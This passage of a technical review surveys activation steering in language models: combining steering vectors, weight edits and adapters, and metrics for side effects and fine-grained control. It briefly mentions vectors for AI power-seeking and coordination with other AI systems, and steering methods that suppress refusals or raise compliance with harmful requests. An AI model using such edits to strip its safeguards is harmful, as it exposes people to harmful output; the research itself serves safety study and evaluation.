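Cosine similarity came much closer to the propagation forecast in predicting the sign of an effect than in rank correlation. In the top tenth of its own predictions, it got the sign right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases across the three models, and the difference from the forecast wasn't statistically significant in any of them. The forecast has a clearer advantage in coverage, because cosine similarity can't predict effects on behaviours that lack a validated steering vector.

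It also misses most of the large effects that someone deploying a steered model would worry about. The top tenth of predictions contained only about a fifth of the largest measured effects, though it predicted the sign of those correctly at least 90% of the time.

The size of an effect is harder to predict because it depends more on the behaviour being measured than on the vector. The measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the vector alone explained 5% to 15%. A list of the behaviours that usually react most to steering identified the largest side effects more reliably than the forecast did, but making a new list requires a matrix of measured effects. The forecast only ranks effects and doesn't estimate their size in points.

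The predictions and the test of them depend on the same LLM judge. Ong and colleagues trained the probes on the judge's scores, then compared the probes' predictions with the judge's scores of steered text. If the judge scores long answers as thorough even when they aren't, the probes will learn the same error, and the test will count the resulting predictions as correct.

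## Controlling several behaviours at once

Someone who wants a model to be warmer and less sycophantic needs two changes at the same time. The simplest way to get them is to add both vectors, each with its own coefficient:

$$h + \alpha_A v_A + \alpha_B v_B.$$

This is composition. It succeeds if each behaviour changes as much as it would with only its own vector. For small coefficients the effects roughly add up, but the side effects add up too. With $r_A$ again as the direction that raises behaviour A fastest, the change in A is

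$$\Delta_A = \alpha_A\, r_A^\top v_A + \alpha_B\, r_A^\top v_B,$$

and the second term is the side effect of the other vector. Perfectly additive effects can therefore still miss the target.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, provide an example. They subtracted a sycophancy vector, added a warmth vector, and counted how often the model preferred the answer that shows each trait in two-option questions:

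| Intervention | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Sycophancy subtracted | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Warmth added | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both | 51.5% | 30.0% |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered warmth by 35 points, and adding the warmth vector raised it by 4.5. If the two effects simply added up, applying both vectors would give a warmth of 31.0%, close to the measured 30.0%. The model ended up much less warm than before because the warmth vector offset only a small part of the drop.

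If the side effects are known, one can choose coefficients that compensate for them. In the first two-dimensional example of the previous section, $v_A$ raised B by 0.5 and $v_B$ lowered A by 0.5, so coefficients of 1.2 and 0.4 would raise both behaviours by exactly 1. This is impractical for warmth, because just returning to 61.5% would take about eight times the coefficient, and steered text usually becomes incoherent long before that.

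### Length, overlap and layers

Effects also stop adding up when the combined push is large, because the later layers are not linear. If $v_A$ and $v_B$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$, the length of their sum is

$$\lVert v_A + v_B \rVert = \sqrt{2 + 2c}.$$

Adding two perpendicular steering vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 1.41. Ogasawara and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.87 between their vectors for seeking power and for coordinating with other AI systems. If both have length 1, their sum has length 1.93, which may push the model past the range where steering works. Subtracting one from the other leaves a length of only 0.51, so most of the intended effect cancels. Vectors added at the same layer combine into a single vector, their sum, but a vector added at a later layer acts on activations that the earlier one has already changed.

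Ogasawara and colleagues propose setting an activation's position along a vector instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. For a unit vector $u$ and a target position $t$, the new activation is

$$x + (t - u^\top x)\,u.$$

An activation that is already at the target doesn't move. With two overlapping vectors, though, setting the second position disturbs the first. They therefore write the activation as

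$$x = r + z_1u_1 + z_2u_2,$$

where $r$ is perpendicular to both vectors, and set $z_1$ and $z_2$ together.

They then varied the strength of one trait and measured how much the other trait's score changed. For strongly overlapping pairs, the standard deviation of that score was 1.51 with plain addition and 0.83 with the new method. Setting the positions one after the other gave 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second, an average of 0.67. So most of the improvement comes from setting positions instead of adding vectors, and the shared coordinates mainly make the order irrelevant.

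In the warmth example, the new method raised warmth from 30.0% to 43.0% at the same level of sycophancy, but this was still well below the unsteered model's 61.5%. Ogasawara and colleagues attribute the gap partly to their data, which contain hardly any examples that are warm without being sycophantic.

### Suppressing three traits together

Perin and colleagues made the broadest comparison of methods. They summed their edits for evil, hallucination and sycophancy, kept the settings from the single-trait experiments, and again used system prompts that elicit the traits. To show whether the edits interfere, each cell below gives the score from the matching single edit, then the score from all three together on the same model. For GSM8K, the first number is the worst of the three single-edit scores. Lower is better for the traits and higher is better for GSM8K.

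| Model and method | Evil | Hallucination | Sycophancy | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Activation steering | 58.67 → 17.05 | 79.13 → 56.22 | 53.65 → 28.34 | 74.91 → 55.04 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.13 → 0.51 | 5.31 → 12.46 | 5.31 → 2.11 | 72.78 → 32.30 |
| Training-free task vector | 0.49 → 0.03 | 1.85 → 1.54 | 14.62 → 1.94 | 76.72 → 79.15 |
| Plain task vector | 8.59 → 0.25 | 26.02 → 44.71 | 32.29 → 6.16 | 75.59 → 32.90 |
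| Contrastive weight steering | 1.64 → 0.00 | 3.26 → 5.55 | 24.91 → 5.50 | 0.30 → 1.52 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | | | | |
| Activation steering | 12.77 → 1.17 | 38.61 → 29.16 | 10.88 → 3.30 | 74.30 → 6.22 |
| Steer2Edit | 0.00 → 2.10 | 34.31 → 36.46 | 3.69 → 10.69 | 0.80 → 3.71 |
| Training-free task vector | 0.17 → 0.00 | 0.14 → 0.81 | 3.14 → 0.13 | 72.63 → 69.60 |
| Plain task vector | 24.46 → 3.19 | 33.66 → 31.83 | 10.48 → 6.52 | 76.72 → 74.00 |
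| Contrastive weight steering | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.05 | 5.79 → 6.83 | 15.69 → 60.50 |

When all three contrastive weight steering edits were combined in Llama, GSM8K accuracy fell to 1.52%, mainly because of the hallucination edit, which reduced it to 0.30% on its own. Combining only the evil and sycophancy edits left it at 76.88%. With activation steering in Qwen, the loss came from combining the vectors. No single vector brought GSM8K accuracy below 74%, but all three together brought it down to 6.22%, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 70.60%. Perin and colleagues had tuned each vector separately and then added all three at the same layer, so the combined steering was probably too strong.

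Plain task vectors in Llama also seem to interfere. The hallucination score was 26.02 with the hallucination edit alone, 27.74 when the evil edit was added, 24.79 when the sycophancy edit was added instead, and 44.71 with all three. With all three, coherence on the evil and sycophancy prompts was down to about 59 out of 100 and GSM8K accuracy had more than halved, so the model may have made more things up because it was damaged. In Qwen, the combined edit did slightly better on hallucination than the single one.

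The training-free vectors combine best. In Llama, combining them lowered all three trait scores further, and the largest rise in either model was 0.67 points. However, the test favours them because each single edit also lowered the other two traits, which helps explain why the combined edit suppressed sycophancy better than the sycophancy edit did. Entanglement helps when all the requested changes go in the same direction. Perin and colleagues combined only suppressions, and lowering sycophancy while raising a trait entangled with it would be a harder test. So many scores were near zero that one also can't tell whether the effects are additive.

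Combining all three edits lowered Llama's coherence on the sycophancy prompts, which the table doesn't show. Coherence fell from 90.24 with the sycophancy edit alone to 61.14 with all three, below the minimum of 70 used in tuning for amplification. Nearly all of this drop occurred with just the hallucination and sycophancy edits combined, which gave a coherence of 62.29, although each alone kept it at 84 or higher.

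### Output language and conciseness

Earlier attempts to combine steering vectors had mixed results. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of them. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) merged several vectors into one and mostly failed, while Stolfo and colleagues (2025) successfully combined two formatting instructions by adding each vector at a different layer. Kang and colleagues suspected that poor choices of layer and strength explained the failures.

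They tested this on two Llama and two Qwen models, from 8 to 70 billion parameters, with vectors for output language and conciseness. For each of nine languages, the language vector was the difference in means between instructions in that language and English ones. They computed the conciseness vector from 540 prompts with and without an added request such as "Be concise". They scaled every vector to length 1, tried four layers and five strengths for each behaviour, and combined the vectors at the layers where each had worked best alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, they added the language vector at layer 6 with a coefficient of 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with a coefficient of 6. At the latest of the four layers, language steering failed almost completely at every strength.

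They scored each combination on three measures: the share of answers in the requested language, the relevance of the answers according to an LLM judge, and conciseness, defined as

$$1 - \min\!\left(\frac{L_{\text{steered}}}{L_{\text{baseline}}},\, 1\right),$$

where $L$ is the length in tokens. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

Both changes often appeared together. Qwen2.5-14B did best, with high scores for most languages, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst. But the combination's average score was usually lower than that of a prompt asking for a short answer in the target language, and results varied a lot between languages. One answer that Kang and colleagues list as a success, to a question about vaccination and herd immunity, says in faulty German that vaccines prevent infection but never mentions herd immunity.

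Kang and colleagues link the uneven results to overlap between the vectors. The language and conciseness vectors are close to perpendicular at most depths, but their cosine similarity becomes slightly positive in late layers. Across the experiments, composition tended to worsen results most for languages whose vectors had a cosine similarity with the behaviour vector further from zero. Kang and colleagues suggest that composition may require nearly perpendicular vectors, but call the evidence preliminary.

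Cosine similarity has a weak record of predicting side effects, and there are other reasons to be cautious about attributing the low conciseness scores to interference between the vectors. The overlap appears in late layers, but the vectors were added at two different, earlier layers. The similarity was also highest for languages that need more tokens for the same text, and the extra tokens would directly lower the conciseness score if the baseline answers are in English. An answer with 40% of the baseline's content scores 0.6 in English, but only 0.4 in a language that needs 1.5 times as many tokens. Token counts could therefore produce both the overlap and the low scores without any interference.

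Comparing the combined score with the score for language alone also doesn't show whether adding conciseness weakened the language control, because the score for language alone averages only two measures, language and relevance. If both are perfect and conciseness is 0.5, the score for language alone is 1 and the combined score is 0.75, even though the language control is no worse.

### Adding and subtracting personality traits

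Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) control personality with vector arithmetic in *PERSONA*. They computed ten difference-in-means vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, such as "outgoing" and "solitary" for extraversion. They scale these vectors to set the strength of a trait, add them to combine traits and subtract them to suppress traits, all at one layer.

Scaling works, but not equally for every trait. These are LLM judge scores from 0 to 100 for four of the ten vectors:

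| Vector | Coefficient -1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Equal coefficients don't change every trait equally, so anyone combining vectors has to calibrate each one first. A coefficient of 1 adds about 40 points of outgoingness but only 5 of self-interest, and Feng and colleagues attribute the small increase in self-interest to safety training. The same coefficient adds almost no dependability, because the unsteered model already scores near the top of that scale.

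A test of vector addition and subtraction used a 44-item personality questionnaire rewritten as scenarios, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the steered model's answers from 1 to 5. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" gave high scores for both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "solitary" from "outgoing" raised extraversion more than "outgoing" alone did. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high but lowered agreeableness.

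The last result is the most informative because only that combination had to raise one trait and lower a different one. The model already scored 90.8 out of 100 for compassion without steering, so the first combination had little room to increase it. "Outgoing" and "solitary" are opposite ends of one trait and have roughly opposite vectors, so subtracting one from the other is close to using a larger coefficient. Feng and colleagues also report that their method nearly matches fine-tuning on PersonalityBench, an existing test (9.60 against 9.61), but an average score doesn't show how well traits combine.

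Adapters can be combined in the same way, by summing their weight changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, combining the Big Five adapters that suppress conscientiousness and amplify extraversion left each of those traits close to where its own adapter alone had put it. The effects on the other three traits were harder to predict. Openness and neuroticism could also be turned up and down fairly independently.

When five adapters were combined, one for each trait, the limit was their total strength. MMLU accuracy probably falls little if the five coefficients sum to about 2 or less, an average of only 0.4 per trait. Above that, a larger drop is much more likely, though it depends on the adapters.

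Combining the adapters for more agreeableness and more conscientiousness, at adjusted strengths, reduced compliance with harmful requests while barely increasing refusals of harmless ones, which neither adapter had done alone. The agreeableness adapter alone made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The conscientiousness adapter alone had little effect on refusals of harmless requests. The two adapters may interact, or the adjusted strengths may explain part of the improvement.

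### Interventions that depend on the input

Feng and colleagues also tried replacing the fixed sum with one that adapts to the conversation. Before each reply, the model reads its character description and the user's message and predicts a coefficient between -2 and 2 for each trait. The method drops traits with coefficients from -0.5 to 0.5 and adds the vectors for the rest. This requires an extra run of the model per reply but no training. The method had win rates of up to 91% on Feng and colleagues' own benchmark of 800 dialogue scenarios.

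Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, instead train the system to decide, token by token, which vectors to add. Their method, MAT-Steer, changes an activation $a$ to

$$f(a) = a + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t(a)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(a) = \sigma(w_t a + b_t).$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the vector for attribute $t$, and the gate $G_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should open at "harmed" and stay nearly closed at "the".

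Training adjusts the vectors and gates together, with four aims:

- Activations from undesirable answers should come to resemble those from desirable ones in their whole distribution, not only in their average.
- The gates should stay closed on answers that are already good.
- Few gates should open on any one token.
- The vectors should be close to perpendicular, although the method tolerates some overlap.

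Finally, the method rescales each changed activation to its original length, which prevents the combined vectors from making it ever longer.

The gates do seem selective. On toxic sentences from a dataset that Nguyen and colleagues had not used for training, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the others 0.14. On neutral sentences the toxicity gate averaged 0.08. They then steered Llama 3.1 8B for truthfulness, low toxicity and low bias at once, and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test for each:

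| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.91 | 48.10 | 51.77 |
| Merged adapters, one per attribute | 53.26 | 54.65 | 55.38 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers (DPO) | 56.10 | 55.94 | 57.51 |
| Inference-time intervention, fixed strength | 52.68 | 52.55 | 53.45 |
| LITO, the best other steering method overall | 58.63 | 54.08 | 58.14 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

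With a tenth of the TruthfulQA training data, MAT-Steer still reached 60.05% on that test, more than fine-tuning achieved with all of it. Keeping the gates closed on good answers seems to matter more than pushing the vectors towards being perpendicular. TruthfulQA accuracy fell to 57.37% without the first rule, but only to 59.69% without the second. This comparison covers only TruthfulQA, so it doesn't show how either rule affects toxicity or bias.

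Nguyen and colleagues also compared free-text answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. MAT-Steer beat LITO in 55.82% of comparisons and fixed intervention in 71.56%. But the winner was the answer with the higher average over the five scores, so a much more helpful answer could win even if it was less coherent.

The training therefore raises average scores and produces an intervention that mostly leaves unproblematic text alone. But it needs labelled examples of every attribute (1,000 each for the free-text experiment), and adding an attribute later probably means training again, because the vectors are trained against one another.

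It is unclear whether a simpler method could do as well. Without gates, Ogasawara and colleagues report gains of 10.0 points on BBQ, 6.0 on Toxigen and 15.5 on TruthfulQA, compared with 8.5, 9.5 and 12.0 for MAT-Steer. But they could not reproduce MAT-Steer's data split, and their unsteered model scored 89.0% on Toxigen, while Nguyen and colleagues' unsteered model scored 48.1%. Much of the difference may arise because Ogasawara and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the MAT-Steer figures come from the version without instruction tuning. Ogasawara and colleagues' results were slightly better on all three tests when they skipped the shared coordinates and set each trait separately.

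## What counts as successful fine-grained control

Most comparisons of steering methods rank them by how strongly the intended behaviour appears in the output, but a strong effect isn't enough to show fine-grained control. Suppose a vector raises the formality score of a letter from 40 to 80 out of 100. The user may have wanted 60, the letter may now be twice as long and much harder to read, and the same vector may do nothing to the next letter.

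Stronger steering doesn't reliably fix the last problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of the prompts barely responded to steering vectors at ordinary strengths. A coefficient of 8 almost always shifted the model's preference between two answers, but the text the model wrote was often incoherent or off topic. Measuring only the preference would miss this failure.

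### Steering error and its two parts

An alternative is to measure how far the output is from what the user asked for. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, score a text on several behavioural dimensions, each scaled from 0 to 1, so that every text becomes a point. Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the text the user asked for and $\hat z$ the text the model produced. The steering error is the distance between the last two:

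$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert.$$

A model can miss the target by changing the right thing too much or too little, or by changing something else. To distinguish these, let $u$ be the unit vector that points from the original text to the requested one, and split the error $e = z^* - \hat z$ into a part along $u$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\lvert e^\top u \rvert}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{side-effect share} = \frac{\lVert e - (e^\top u)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}.$$

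Miscalibration is relative to the change the user requested, and the side-effect share is relative to the change that occurred. Chang and colleagues call the side-effect share "orthogonality", which is confusing because researchers usually want their steering vectors to be orthogonal, whereas the best score on this measure is zero.

For example, suppose that the two dimensions are reading difficulty and formality. A text starts at (0.3, 0.3), and the user wants it to be harder to read but no more formal, at (0.7, 0.3). The model produces a text at (0.6, 0.5). Then

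$$\text{steering error} = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.224,$$

$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.25, \qquad \text{side-effect share} = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.555.$$

The reading difficulty rose by three-quarters of the requested amount, which would be a fairly good result if we measured only difficulty. But the text also became noticeably more formal. The side-effect share is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual change, and that angle is about 34 degrees here.

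Reporting any one of these numbers alone can be misleading. If the model makes the text easier instead of harder and ends at (0.1, 0.3), the side-effect share is 0, but the miscalibration is 1.5. A model that returns the text unchanged also has no side effects, but its miscalibration is 1. The share can also be high when the text barely changes, because it is a proportion. For example, a text that moves by 0.02 in the requested direction and 0.02 in another has a share of 0.71, although no reader would notice either change.

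### A test with text rewriting

Chang and colleagues applied these measures to a task in which a model rewrites a text to order. They used four dimensions that a program can compute. Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, and length is the number of words. Lexical diversity is the average length of a stretch of text before its ratio of distinct words to total words falls below a threshold, usually 0.72, which makes it less dependent on length than the simple ratio. Formality depends on the percentages of different kinds of words:

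$$F = \tfrac12\,(\text{nouns} + \text{adjectives} + \text{prepositions} + \text{articles} - \text{pronouns} - \text{verbs} - \text{adverbs} - \text{interjections} + 100).$$

This formula doesn't include word length or sentence length, which determine the reading grade. Formality and reading difficulty tend to rise together in real writing, but a writer can change one score without changing the other.

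The original texts came from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of television episodes. Chang and colleagues scaled each dimension so that 0 to 1 covers the middle 95% of these texts. The reading difficulty scale runs from grade 2.8 to grade 12.9, so a step of 0.1 is about one school year. The main test had 64 texts with 32 requests each. Every request asked for changes of 0.1 to 0.7 in three randomly chosen dimensions and left the fourth alone. The prompt used "slightly" for changes below 0.2 and "much" for those above 0.5, and the scoring rounded requests and outputs to the same ranges to avoid penalising models for the vagueness of these words.

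They sampled the requests evenly because users ask for some combinations much more often than others. "More formal and longer" is common, while "more formal but shorter" is rare. A benchmark built from common requests can hide entanglement completely. For example, a model might raise both formality and length by 0.4 whenever someone asks for more formality. Its error is 0 if the user wanted both to rise by 0.4, and 0.8 if the user wanted formality to rise by 0.4 and length to fall by 0.4. The average error is 0.08 if nine requests in ten are of the first kind, and 0.4 if the two kinds are equally common.

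Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for outputs with random scores. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were mainly better at making the right amount of change. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 in the 70B version, but side effects hardly improved. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect share of any model, 0.718, at which the unrequested part of the change is slightly larger than the requested part.

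Some of this seems to happen because models tend to change reading difficulty and formality together. Llama 3.3 70B had a steering error of 0.404 when a request moved both in the same direction, and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models tested had the same problem. Even when the prompt mentioned only reading difficulty, Llama tended to make the text more formal as well.

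The study does not cover current models. Its newest OpenAI model is the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1, and there seems to be no published repeat of the test with models from 2026. Newer models may well follow such requests better, but the newer models in the study were mostly better at getting the amount of change right, not at avoiding side effects.

The formulas also capture only part of what people mean by these words. Chang and colleagues asked a small language model which of two versions of a text was longer, more formal and so on. It agreed with the formulas in 84% of cases for length, 73% for both formality and reading difficulty, and only 67% for lexical diversity. Guessing would give about 50%. Some of the disagreement may come from the model's own errors.

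### Prompting, sampling and training

Chang and colleagues tested whether better prompts would reduce miscalibration and side effects. They tried telling Llama 3.1 8B not to change anything else, giving it specific editing instructions, and having it plan its edits first. Adding instructions and dropping the warning against other changes lowered miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Some prompts also reduced the side effects slightly, but the side effects remained severe with every prompt.

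Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error, worked better. With only four versions, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404 and a side-effect share of 0.673, both better than any larger model achieved with a single attempt. The small model can therefore produce better rewrites but rarely does so on the first try. Further gains take many more samples, because each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also needs a program that can measure every relevant dimension, which is easy for length but not for flattery.

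They then trained the same model by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs with a low steering error. To keep the problem simple, they used only reading difficulty and formality and asked for a change in one of them at a time. The table gives averages on 1,024 requests about new texts:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
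| Best of 128 versions, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error cut that error by 60% and beat the best of 128 attempts, but the side-effect share rose slightly. The low share before training is misleading, because the model had returned the text unchanged for 13% of the requests and its average miscalibration of 0.986 was close to the 1 that an unchanged text would get. The fourth row shows the risk of optimising selectivity alone. That model has almost no side effects, but it is worse at what the user asked for than a model that returns every text unchanged.

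Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests that change both dimensions. Before training, the average side-effect share was 0.216 for requests that follow the usual correlation and 0.330 for those that go against it. After training, the shares were 0.322 and 0.317, and they interpret this smaller gap as better independent control. But a smaller gap isn't an improvement in itself, and this one closed mostly because the share rose for requests that follow the correlation. The model had also changed the texts very little before training, which complicates the comparison.

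One of Chang and colleagues' examples, a request to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, provides better evidence. The untrained model replaced short words with long ones, raising the average from 1.1 to 1.7 syllables per word, which adds about seven grades to the reading level. The trained model also used longer words (1.4 syllables on average) but cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. By the Flesch–Kincaid formula, these changes nearly cancel, and the reading level falls by about 0.4 grades. This is what separate control of the two scores requires, but they chose the example because it showed the largest improvement.

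### The ratio of effect to side effects

Measuring steering error requires a target for every dimension. Most work on steering vectors only tries to increase or decrease one behaviour, so researchers compare the size of the intended change with the size of the changes in other behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, make this comparison for five steering methods and three models, using 18 datasets in nine areas. They steer models to suppress refusals, reduce two kinds of hallucination or reduce two kinds of social bias, and then measure the effects in all the other areas as well.

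If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ the score after it, with 1 the best possible score, their two measures are

$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y_d' - y_d)^2},$$

where $T$ contains the datasets for the target and $O$ those for everything else. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that steering closes. Entanglement is the typical size of the other changes, and it counts improvements as well as losses. The ratios of the two for Llama 3.1 8B were:

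| Method | Suppressing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, removed from activations | 6.70 | 0.30 | 5.61 |
| Difference in means, set to the level of the negative examples | 7.91 | 0.33 | 4.19 |
| Difference in means from two-option questions, added | 0.90 | 0.79 | 4.26 |
| First principal component, added | 0.54 | 1.76 | 2.13 |
| First principal component of random differences, added at several layers | -0.29 | 0.20 | 1.42 |

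No method is best for every target, and a high ratio doesn't guarantee a useful effect. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the method in the last row had ratios of 7.05 and 8.37 for bias, but even the successful bias interventions closed less than a fifth of the gap.

The ratio also depends on the model's initial score, because only the numerator is measured relative to the remaining gap. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.92 closes 20% of the gap, while raising one from 0.10 to 0.12 closes about 2%. With an entanglement of 0.02 in both cases, the ratios are 10 and 1.1, although steering moved every score by the same amount. Because entanglement is an average, it can also be low even when one dataset changes a lot. If one dataset in 16 changes by 0.40 and the rest stay the same, entanglement is only 0.10. The selectivity ratio avoids this problem because it divides by the largest side effect.

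The individual side effects are therefore more informative than the ratio. Methods with the same target had different side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B to make fewer unsupported claims, the principal-component vector also made it contradict a supplied text less often, while the vector from two-option questions made it do so more often. Side effects also depended on the model. Steering against hallucination moved political opinions to the right by as much as 25% in some cases and to the left by as much as 28% in others. A list of side effects from one paper may not apply to another vector for the same behaviour.

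### Steering vectors against prompts

Someone with a working prompt has little reason to use a steering vector unless the vector does something better. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison as of October 2026. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. An LLM judge scores how clearly the target concept appears in an answer, on a scale from 0 to 2.

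They measure side effects on eleven scores: fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. If $x_j(\alpha)$ is score $j$ at steering coefficient $\alpha$, arranged so that higher is better, and $s_j$ is the range of its scale, the composite side effect is

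$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}.$$

A value of 0.10 means the scores fell by an average of 10% of their ranges. For methods with an adjustable strength, Yang and colleagues varied the coefficient and plotted the target effect against the side effects. This is fairer than comparing methods at one arbitrary setting.

Several activation steering methods produced more of the target concept than the main prompt, but all of those also had larger side effects. The strongest candidate, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and adapts its strength to each token. It raised the target score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Trained vectors generally had a better trade-off between target effect and side effects than vectors computed directly from activations, such as a difference in means.

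Weighting the eleven scores equally is somewhat arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. For both models, in more than 99.8% of these sets, no other method dominated the prompt. When most of the weight fell on a few scores, the figure dropped to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the weights, but someone who needs a stronger effect and can accept more side effects might still prefer A-PSR.

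The suite provides less evidence about narrow behaviours. Its concepts come from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, and the model is prompted to include related content even where it seems out of place. This is closer to adding a topic to an answer than to changing the answer's style. The eleven side effects also don't include neighbouring behaviours, so a formality vector that made every text harder to read might not lose any points. The two models date from 2024, and newer ones could change the comparison in either direction.

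Xu and colleagues also found that prompting worked better overall, mostly because difference-in-means vectors failed on requests for exact wording. On a score from 0 to 4 that combines the target concept, instruction-following and fluency, a simple prompt averaged 3.10 in Gemma 2 9B and the vectors averaged 1.98. Excluding those requests, the averages were 3.09 and 2.93.

### What a vector would have to show

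An evaluation should first check for the target effect, because a vector that does nothing would pass any test for side effects. The effect should appear in text that the model writes freely, on prompts not used to build or tune the vector. An average can hide prompts on which the vector had no effect, so the results should also give the share of prompts on which it had one. They should also include a comparison with a random vector of the same length.

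Fine-grained control also requires intermediate amounts. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked models for five levels of a quality such as humour and had GPT-4.1 compare the resulting texts in pairs, which gives a ranking. They then computed the rank correlation between the requested and the observed order,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

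where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of text $i$ and $n$ is the number of texts. With five levels, a perfect order gives 1, and swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.9. This checks that more of the request produces more of the behaviour, but not that the steps have the right size. Five texts that differ only slightly in humour could still get a perfect score, so one needs miscalibration as well.

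Selectivity distinguishes a praise vector from a vector for general friendliness. To test it, researchers have to choose which related behaviours to measure before they look at the results, since a vector will always seem selective if nobody measures its side effects. For praise, the list might include agreement, warmth, optimism, response length and willingness to point out mistakes. A full cross-effect matrix is the most thorough test, but a short list of related behaviours requires far fewer measurements.

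Some of the test requests should ask for combinations of traits that don't usually occur together. If formality and reading difficulty normally rise together, a vector for formality can look accurate on every request for formal, difficult text without separating the two. Only a request for formal but easy text can reveal the problem. Other such requests might ask the model to praise users more while agreeing with them less, or to give shorter answers that still seem expert. Results on these requests should be reported separately, because an average over all requests can hide them.

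The experiments on combining vectors showed that those that work separately can fail together, and prompts have the same weakness. Labroo and colleagues paired qualities that people can easily tell apart and asked models for a level of each. In stories by an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation for humour was 0.81 when the prompt asked only for humour and 0.33 when it also asked for a randomly chosen level of persuasiveness. For Gemma 3 12B, it fell from 0.95 to 0.74. For Qwen3-14B, it fell only from 0.92 to 0.88, so this interference isn't inevitable. They tested only prompting, but their method would work for vectors too. A test of composition should include pairs in which one behaviour has to rise and the other has to fall.

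A vector should also work outside the setting in which researchers built it, and the side effects need checking there as much as the target does. Yang and colleagues built their interventions with English data and then used prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows four methods in the smaller Gemma model, with the English result first and the average for the other languages second. All three measures have a scale from 0 to 2:

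| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers (RePS) | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.48 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.43 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |

The difference-in-means vector added as much of the target concept in the other languages as in English, but it damaged relevance and fluency more than twice as much. A transfer test that measured only the target concept would have missed this extra damage. Other languages are only one kind of new context, and for conversational behaviours one would also want to test different subjects and longer conversations.

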